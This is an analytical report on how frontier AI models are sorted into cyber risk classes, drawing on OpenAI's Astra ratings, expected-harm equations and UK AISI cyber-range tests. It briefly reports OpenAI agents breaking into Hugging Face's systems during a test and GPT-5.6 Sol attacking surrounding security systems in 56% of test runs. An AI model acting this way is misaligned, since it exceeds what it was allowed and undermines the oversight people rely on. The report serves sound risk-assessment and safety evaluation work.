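A change in circumstances can affect classification under some schemes but not others. If the developer's revenue doubled, the developer would count as large under California's law, even though the model hadn't changed. If criminals found a cheap substitute that didn't use generative AI, the model would add less harm, but OpenAI would still classify it as High because its abilities hadn't changed.

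*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) argues that cyber risk is well suited to classes based on expected harm. The field has established methods and a record of attacks from before AI to compare with. Small harms will probably appear before large ones, since attackers will exploit weak systems first. Victims also report many incidents. According to the paper, developers have mostly relied on capability tests so far because these are fairly simple to run and don't require an estimate of how likely an attack is. Estimating expected harm from a capability requires a model of attackers, targets and release conditions.

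### How OpenAI applied its levels

OpenAI has the longest public record of sorting models into cyber risk classes. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model might reach its High class, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into practice systems to find hidden text.

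In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a release as High in cybersecurity. It did this as a precaution because it had no definite proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High.

OpenAI used the same reasoning one level up in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026). It said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that view the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. The finding was preliminary and not yet a classification, but OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard.

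On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model at the Critical level and set out some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious browser vulnerabilities made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this second test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during it.

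Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI measured some of these abilities with the wider access it gives approved defenders, so the class describes the underlying model rather than the restricted version most people use.

This is strong evidence of ability, but it is harder to match to the threshold's wording. The first Critical test requires success in "many" hardened critical systems, but the examples in the announcement come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as the slightly weaker condition of working without a person guiding each step. The company said it based the classification on its investigation as a whole. Readers of the announcement can't tell how many systems OpenAI counted or how much human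 help it allowed.

OpenAI chose the higher class, so any looseness in the wording led to a more cautious result in this case. A developer that wanted the lower class could use the same looseness to justify it. For now, the developer decides which class applies, unless an outside body has the power to check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at the model's release on September 3, confirmed the Critical rating. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI rated this model Critical as well, up from High for the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

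The framework behind these ratings is changing. OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but still applied the 2025 wording to Astra in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It also says the company was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model's cyber class is now one of several factors that decide whether OpenAI advances it.

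### What a wrong class costs

Putting a model in too high a class wastes money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much. On August 18, a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The August 7 finding also required OpenAI to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, not only in training and tests. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

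The risk class caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until August 28. It attributed these decisions partly to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the delay came from the classification alone.

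Excessive caution also hinders defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, which can leave vulnerabilities open for longer. OpenAI says that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and that it has sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers of Linux. GPT-6 Cyber is itself in the Critical class, so a high rating doesn't have to keep every defender out. How much a high rating hinders defenders depends on how quickly the developer can vet them.

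A model placed in too low a class will lack safeguards it needs, and the Hugging Face incident shows what can happen without them, although it wasn't strictly a classification error as far as is publicly known. OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used on released models would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to the agents in that test. A class whose main duties begin at release does little about a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Caputo and colleagues had recommended in 2025 that developers classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

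A developer might take the precautions for a higher risk class before it is sure a model belongs there, because the harm they could prevent may far exceed their cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that the extra precautions cost $100 million and would prevent $5 billion in harm if the model did belong in the higher class. They would be worth their cost if the probability that it belongs there were above 2%, so waiting for proof once the probability passed that level would be a mistake.

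OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" is similar in intent to this rule but doesn't specify a percentage. A developer can rarely rule anything out completely, so a literal reading would cover almost any strong model, while a loose reading would let a developer dismiss a 10% chance as too remote. Stating even a rough probability would be more useful.

How easily the developer can correct the mistake also matters. The forum post that criticised OpenAI's levels expressed relatively little concern about cyber misuse of models that run on the developer's own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the developer could then withdraw the model. That argument doesn't work for an open-weight model, whose developer can't recall the copies. It is also weaker for attacks that spread by themselves, as NotPetya did, because the first misuse anyone notices may already be large.

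An accurate capability class can still mislead about which model is more dangerous to run. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard cyber tasks would, instead of solving them, attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. OpenAI later cautioned that passing such tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason to use the EU code's option of including propensities in a risk tier.

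### How far outsiders can check a class

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough review of the company frameworks. The researchers, all currently or formerly at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, with each of the four areas counting for a quarter of the total score.

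On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

| Developer | Overall score | Score for risk analysis, which includes thresholds |
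|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

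The total scores are weak evidence of how well a company classifies cyber risk. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with good practices but a short document would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a developer could earn marks for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. Anthropic came first with version 2.2 of its policy, which had no settled cyber threshold.

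Most developers used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for measurable thresholds. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, gives a figure for severe harm but doesn't say what chance of that harm is too high. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

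OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also had clauses that allowed the companies to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer released similar capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. An auditor would have to assess the whole industry before deciding whether one company had kept its promise.

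Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility across different models and contexts while the science of assessing these risks is still young. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold so that it could keep studying the risk. It argued that by the time a model reached a given cyber ability, there might be evidence that strict safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders were using the same ability.

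OpenAI's test results lend these arguments some support, because they suggest that a numerical threshold fixed in 2024 could easily have been wrong by 2026. Scores on the capture-the-flag exercise nearly tripled in three months, so a threshold tied to it would soon have been out of date. A perfect score on ExploitBench was so uninformative that OpenAI had to build another test.

A developer can revise a threshold and still be bound by it if it publishes the new version and its reasons before testing the next model. Problems arise when a threshold is so vague that the developer can interpret it after seeing the results, or when the developer removes it. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

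## Calculating the expected harm behind a risk class

A threshold stated as expected harm is hard to reinterpret after the test results are in, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues calculated expected harm for cyber risk to express the companies' differently worded thresholds in one unit, dollars of added harm per year, and to propose a common minimum threshold that outsiders could test.

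### The equations

The calculation divides cyberattacks into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware against large firms. For each pathway:

E = N × P × h

The expected harm per year, E, is the number of attempts per year, N, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, P, times the average harm from a success, h. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, E is $100 million a year.

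A model adds to harm that attackers would do anyway, so the next equation subtracts a baseline:

ΔE = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The values marked 1 describe a world in which attackers have the model, and those marked 0 describe a world without AI. Σ sums the differences for all pathways, and ΔE is the total added harm. A model can increase harm by making attacks more frequent, more successful or more damaging.

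P is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every stage of the attack chain:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here n is the number of stages, and each p is the probability that an attacker who has completed all the earlier stages completes that one. An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. If phishing gets an intruder into a network with probability 0.3, and exploiting an unpatched flaw independently does so with probability 0.2, the probability that at least one of them works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44.

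The last equation adjusts for the release condition, r:

Eᵣ = sᵣ × ΔE

Eᵣ is the added harm under that condition. The multiplier sᵣ compares attackers' exposure to the model with their exposure through a public API, a service that anyone can connect to their own software. It equals 1 for a public API and is lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, which users can copy, retrain and strip of safeguards.

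### How small improvements compound

Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time, so a moderate improvement at each stage makes overall success more than ten times as likely.

Now suppose one stage is much harder, with a 0.05 chance of success, and the model doesn't help with it. Raising the chance of success at each of the other four stages from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the overall chance from about 0.3% to only about 2%.

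But 2% is more than six times 0.3%, so expected harm on this pathway would also rise more than sixfold if N and h stayed the same. The bottleneck is also less reassuring when there are more attempts. A 2% success rate means two successes a year at 100 attempts and 20,000 at a million.

### Six steps for filling in the numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method that this calculation builds on. It has six steps:

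1. Choose the scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, which they narrow down using past incidents and plausibility.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from historical rates and incident reports.
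4. Choose indicators of the model's ability, usually benchmarks. A benchmark has to be relevant to the stage, accepted by researchers, and hard enough that the leading models still fail much of it.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change with the model's ability. For example, how likely is a crime group to develop a certain type of malware if its model can reliably solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty? The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them, giving a range as well as a best guess.
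6. Combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each number, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to show how likely different amounts of harm are.

To test the third step, the researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

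In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), many of the same researchers applied the method to cyberattacks. In one ransomware scenario, ten groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack causes $0.8 million in harm. The total harm is about $102 million a year.

They checked this against what criminals earn. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of ten members before costs, which they considered plausible for people who might earn $30,000 a year in a legal job. This kind of check can catch an error of a factor of a hundred, but probably not a factor of two.

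Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the study's main indicators were two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator. Expert estimates tied to Cybench scores are therefore of little use for comparing newer models.

### A baseline of $500 billion a year

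The third step needs an estimate of the harm attackers already do. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, put it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and then built their own from three sources:

- a UK government survey of businesses, scaled up to the world, which gave about $200 billion in direct losses and the cost of responding to attacks;
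- a US academic survey of individuals, also scaled up, which gave about $200 billion in direct losses;
- figures for global spending on cybersecurity, which gave about $100 billion in further defence costs.

The total includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often commit fraud with data stolen in a breach. It leaves out lost business, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and deaths. The largest uncertainty may come from scaling up losses in two rich countries, since these are an imperfect guide to losses elsewhere.

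Reported losses are far lower than the global estimate. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024 from 859,532 complaints, about 3% of that estimate. Many victims never file a complaint, and the center mainly counts money that passed from victims to criminals, so most repair and defence costs are missing. The figure also comes from only one country's complaint system. A survey of a representative sample can reach victims who told nobody.

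Some commercial figures are far higher. Cybersecurity Ventures predicted losses of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, 21 times the survey-based estimate. Cybercrime Magazine's *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects Of Cybercrime* (2026) still described that number as a wake-up call. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security vendors have a commercial incentive to publish large figures.

An increase of 0.2% on a baseline of $500 billion a year would add $1 billion a year, and an increase of 20% would add $100 billion. Neither would be visible in the totals, because the top of the estimated range is ten times the bottom.

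### The calculation for one model

Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion across ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals in tier 1 to states in tier 5. They then estimated the effect of giving the public access through an API to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

For this they simplified the second equation by holding harm per success fixed and counting only the extra attempts that AI would bring about. The added harm on each pathway is then q × N₀ × P₁ × h, where N₀ is the baseline number of attempts, q is the number of extra attempts as a share of that baseline, P₁ is the success rate of the extra attempts, and h is the harm per success.

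| Pathway | Tier | N₀, attempts a year | P₀ | h, harm per success | q | P₁ | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 1 | 80 million | 0.10 | $10,000 | 20% | 0.12 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 1 | 20 million | 0.10 | $20,000 | 15% | 0.12 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 | 2 million | 0.17 | $250,000 | 15% | 0.20 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 2 | 500,000 | 0.20 | $550,000 | 10% | 0.30 | $8.25 billion |
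| Ransomware, large firms | 3 | 50,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | 10% | 0.60 | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion, large firms | 3 | 25,000 | 0.50 | $4 million | 10% | 0.60 | $6 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on hardened organisations | 4 | 2,500 | 0.20 | $50 million | 5% | 0.01 | $0.06 billion |
| Supply-chain compromise | 4 | 700 | 0.10 | $500 million | 5% | 0.01 | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 | 60 | 0.10 | $3 billion | 2% | 0.002 | $0.01 billion |
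| National-scale compromise | 5 | 12 | 0.10 | $10 billion | 2% | 0.001 | Under $0.01 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year, or 13.6% of the baseline. Almost three-quarters of it comes from the first four pathways, which involve high-volume ordinary crime. Only the 0.60 success rate in tier 3 comes from a test of the model, in which it fully completed six of ten attempts on a cyber range. The other success rates are the researchers' estimates.

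Counting only extra attempts leaves out existing attackers who start using the model. If those in the first three tiers did so and reached the table's success rates, the same figures would imply another $96.5 billion a year.

### How release conditions change the result

The release multiplier combines five quantities:

s = A × C × T × D + L

A is attackers' access to the model, C is how much of its capability remains after safeguards, T is how much work attackers can put through it, D is the chance that misuse escapes detection, and L is an allowance for leakage. The multiplier can differ by tier.

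| Release condition | Multiplier, from tier 1 to tier 5 | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 for every tier | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 for every tier | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting excludes some attackers much better than others. Anterola and colleagues set A at 0.01 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and close to 1 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. A multiplier of 0.09 for states therefore implies that the remaining safeguards remove about 90% of the risk, but none of the multipliers is based on measurement.

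Auditors could also use the equation to find the highest multiplier a developer could allow, by dividing an acceptable amount of harm by the harm under public access. If the limit is $1 billion a year and the harm under public access is $67.9 billion, the highest multiplier is about 1.5%. A developer that claimed to meet this target would need evidence of how often its identity checks accept impostors and how often users get around its refusals and monitoring.

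The multiplier for open weights probably understates the harm. It counts only one year, but the harm could continue for years because the developer can't recall the copies.

### The proposed threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on capability. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network using no more than 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had done this. The researchers preferred a yes-or-no test because any particular success rate, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute.

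One proposal would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the matter. This doesn't work because, with the type of interval chosen, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once.

The number of trials therefore matters a great deal. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time has about an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials and an 87% chance in a hundred. They want evaluators to set the number of trials in advance but don't say what it should be.

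The harm calculation doesn't support putting the threshold at this point, either. Even with no completions, and so nothing added in tier 3, the other pathways contribute $49.9 billion a year. A developer who followed the $1 billion limit would have to restrict a model well before it reached the threshold.

The paper responds that the threshold rests on the observed change from no completions to some, and would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The harm model explains why that change matters and which release conditions deserve scrutiny. This is consistent, but it means that expected harm has not yet been used to set a class boundary for cyber risk.

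### How far the numbers can be trusted

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the parameters themselves. They picked the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, and some of the results are implausible. The last row implies 1.2 attacks a year costing $10 billion each, or more than one NotPetya every year. The rows also attribute the entire $500 billion to successful attacks, although about $100 billion of it is spending on defence.

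The strong claim, that a release would add more than $1 billion in gross harm, applies only to public access and is fairly robust. Even with a baseline of $100 billion, the bottom of the range, the model would add $13.6 billion a year, far more than the $1 billion limit. At the central estimate, the assumptions about extra attempts would have to be 68 times too high for the total to fall below that limit. The claim that vetted access would keep harm below the limit is much weaker, because it depends on the unmeasured multipliers.

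The calculation doesn't estimate net harm because it leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. When the researchers assumed that defensive AI cancelled all the added harm in tiers 1 and 2, $18.25 billion of the $67.9 billion total remained. But defenders can also use a model to reduce harm from attacks that were happening anyway, and cutting this baseline harm by 13.6% would offset the full $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect could be positive, but say they need more data to determine this.

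Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong, because a predicted tenfold rise in damage that never appeared would prompt a review. But a 13.6% rise is too small to test this way with existing loss data.

Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact overall probability if each one is the chance that attackers who have completed the earlier stages will also complete that stage. But they concede that their figures ignore correlation between stages and don't depend on the attacker's skill.

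Multiplying the average chances of success at each stage can produce a large error. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, with a 0.9 chance of success at each of five stages, and half are unskilled, with a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the five averages gives an overall success rate of about 3%. But skilled attackers succeed 59% of the time and unskilled attackers almost never do, so the true rate is about 30%.

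The paper's own stage figures for breaking into a large firm multiply to 0.084, but its harm calculation uses the 0.60 from the cyber range. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 0.084 would cut the tier 3 contribution from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which can represent this kind of dependence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows that show which variables influence others. Each node has several possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states in the nodes that influence it. New evidence about one node can change the probabilities throughout the network.

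One of their examples estimates how likely an employee is to open a malicious email. The influences include how well AI can write and how good the company's email filter is. Their diagram has no probabilities, so the ones below are invented.

| AI writing skill | Email filter | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Strong | 1% |
| Basic | Weak | 5% |
| Expert | Strong | 6% |
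| Expert | Weak | 20% |

If there is a 50% chance that the AI writes at expert level and a 70% chance that the filter is strong, the employee has a 6.2% chance of opening the email. If a new test raises the estimated chance of expert writing to 90%, the chance that the employee opens the email rises to 9.4%. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. With the original figures, learning that the employee has opened the email raises the probability that the filter was weak from 30% to about 60%.

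Real numbers could come from several kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written phishing, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same work, a model detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. The first result is evidence about writing skill and the second about filtering, and a network can use both.

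They prefer networks to Monte Carlo simulation for rare events because, they argue, simulation typically needs historical data. The contrast seems overstated. Murray and colleagues run their simulations on expert estimates, and a network needs many such estimates too. For example, a node with five influences, each with three states, needs a table of 243 rows.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a network can become obsolete without constant updating and that there are no data to validate it against intolerable outcomes. For now, networks are most useful for showing which assumptions matter and how they interact.

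### Annual totals and rare disasters

The legal threshold of $1 billion applies to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with an annual total, most of which comes from crimes that cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. They say they use the legal figure only as an order of magnitude, and that a total above it indicates large overall exposure, not an incident that would meet the legal definition.

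Their table also gives a rough answer to the legal question. Only the two tier 5 pathways have an average harm above $1 billion per success, and the model would add about one success on those pathways every 380 years. That rate is a minimum for incidents above $1 billion, because attacks on pathways with lower averages can also exceed that amount. For example, the model would add a supply-chain compromise about every three years, with an average harm of $500 million. If one in ten of those exceeded $1 billion, the model would add an incident of that size about every 27 years.

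The tier 5 result depends heavily on success rates of 0.002 and 0.001. The researchers chose these rates because they assumed that a model like Mythos Preview would give little help with state-level operations, which require rare access and long-term stealth. If the extra attempts succeeded as often as existing ones, the model would add one tier 5 success every seven years. The researchers rank the assumption low in importance because it barely affects the annual total, but for mass-harm attacks it matters much more than the phishing figures that dominate that total.

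Expected harm also doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare disasters. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack has the same expected harm as $1 billion of petty fraud every year, though the fraud would be far easier to absorb. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores when there are several paths to harm. A developer could at least publish the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident alongside the expected total.

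Rare attacks may need their own models. Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026) models destructive, self-spreading malware like NotPetya. It treats attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage separately, drawing on past cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Separating capability from willingness is useful because many people who could build such malware may have no wish to release it, whereas a phishing gang has an obvious motive to keep attacking.

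Past cases are less useful for assessing attacks larger than any on record. A catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a report by Matthew van der Merwe summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*. That is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so analysts would have to estimate its probability mainly by studying how the grid could fail.

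## What controlled tests show about the cost of attacks

Anterola and colleagues used only one measured success rate in their harm calculation, and it came from a cyber range, a simulated computer network where researchers can safely measure attack ability. Cyber ranges and smaller exercises provide the best public evidence of how much AI reduces the cost of an attack, but they cover only some of an attacker's costs.

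A test can measure how long a model takes, what the computing costs and roughly how many hours of skilled work the model replaces, but not what an attacker spends on choosing victims, turning stolen access into money or avoiding arrest. Tests also usually leave out the effort of getting a model to cooperate, because testers switch off the safeguards. OpenAI says that in its own set of attempts to talk a model into cyber misuse, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

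The skill an attacker still needs is harder to measure. A model that completes an expert's task alone has the expert's skill, but a beginner might still not know how to set it up, point it at a suitable target or notice that it has gone wrong. Most public tests have the model work alone and don't compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they measure autonomous ability and give only indirect evidence of how much the model would help an attacker.

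### A 32-step attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests frontier models before release, built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the designers planted the weaknesses, so the attack can always be completed.

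AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

Three runs reached step 32, so for the overall average to be 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Mythos Preview's advantage lay largely in the few runs that finished.

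By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished three of ten. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference between the two models, but it is much less likely to explain all these completions, since no earlier model had managed one.

AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens. The models kept getting further as they used more tokens, up to that limit, and AISI expected them to get further with a larger budget. A failed run therefore partly reflects the limit AISI chose, and an attacker with more money could set a higher one.

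### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines. AISI did not plant an attack path in it. AISI gave the models no login details and told them only to gain administrative control of the research network.

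AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs could still have a true success rate of about 80%, but not one near zero.

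The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its other ranges.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. This is useful outside evidence for a classification that OpenAI had made itself. It bears most directly on the second Critical test, which concerns new attack strategies, because Zero Energy supplied the broad goal and hardened target that the test requires. It is more doubtful that the models carried out the attack from start to finish, because a setup error in the range gave them access to internal systems they should have had to reach themselves.

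### The price of a run and the price of an expert

Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra had medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Comparing these prices with wages means assuming that a skilled human attacker costs $100 an hour and needs 20 hours for Zero Energy, the same as AISI's estimate for The Last Ones. Twenty hours is probably too low for a harder network, so this assumption favours the human. The comparison also assumes that the human always succeeds and that setting up the model costs nothing.

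The cost of one success is roughly the cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6. The table uses two assumed prices for the newer Mythos Preview, the same $85 and five times that, because a more capable model may well cost more.

| Model and range | Cost per run | Share that succeed | Cost per success | Human wage at which 20 hours cost the same |
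|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, at the Opus price | $85 | 60% | $142 | $7 an hour |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, at five times that price | $425 | 60% | $708 | $35 an hour |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 | 100% | $429 | $21 an hour |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 | 100% | $168 | $8 an hour |

The human costs $2,000, GPT-6.2 Astra about a twelfth of that, and GPT-6 Astra a little over a fifth. These ratios depend on the human's wage. The ransomware scenario in the previous section assumed criminals who could earn about $30,000 a year in legal work, or roughly $15 an hour. At that rate, 20 hours of human work would cost $300, which is less than GPT-6 Astra costs. GPT-6.2 Astra would still be cheaper than the criminal, at a little over half the price.

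But someone who earns $15 an hour probably couldn't break into Zero Energy. Skilled attackers are scarce as well as expensive, and computing reduces the scarcity more than the expense. A thousand 20-hour attacks would take one expert about ten years of full-time work. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, and an attacker with enough access could do many of them at once. This would raise N, the number of attempts in the expected-harm equation.

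Computing is already a small expense for a successful criminal group. In the same ransomware scenario, each group made 200 attacks a year and collected about $2.1 million. Two hundred runs at $168 would cost $33,600, or 1.6% of that income. Cheaper runs would hardly affect whether such a group attacks, but a better success rate or easier access to a capable model could affect it a great deal.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

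Since ranges are few and slow to build, AISI tracks the pace of progress with a larger set of short exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It defines an exercise's length as the time a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the length of exercise it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they can manage, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

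AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, though it couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take almost two years. But Mythos Preview, announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six exercises rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt.

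That near-perfect score also limits the measurement, because the longest exercise takes an expert about 12 hours and the set can't show how a model would do on longer ones. AISI had few human timings for the six longest exercises and relied partly on experts' guesses, which might be too high or too low.

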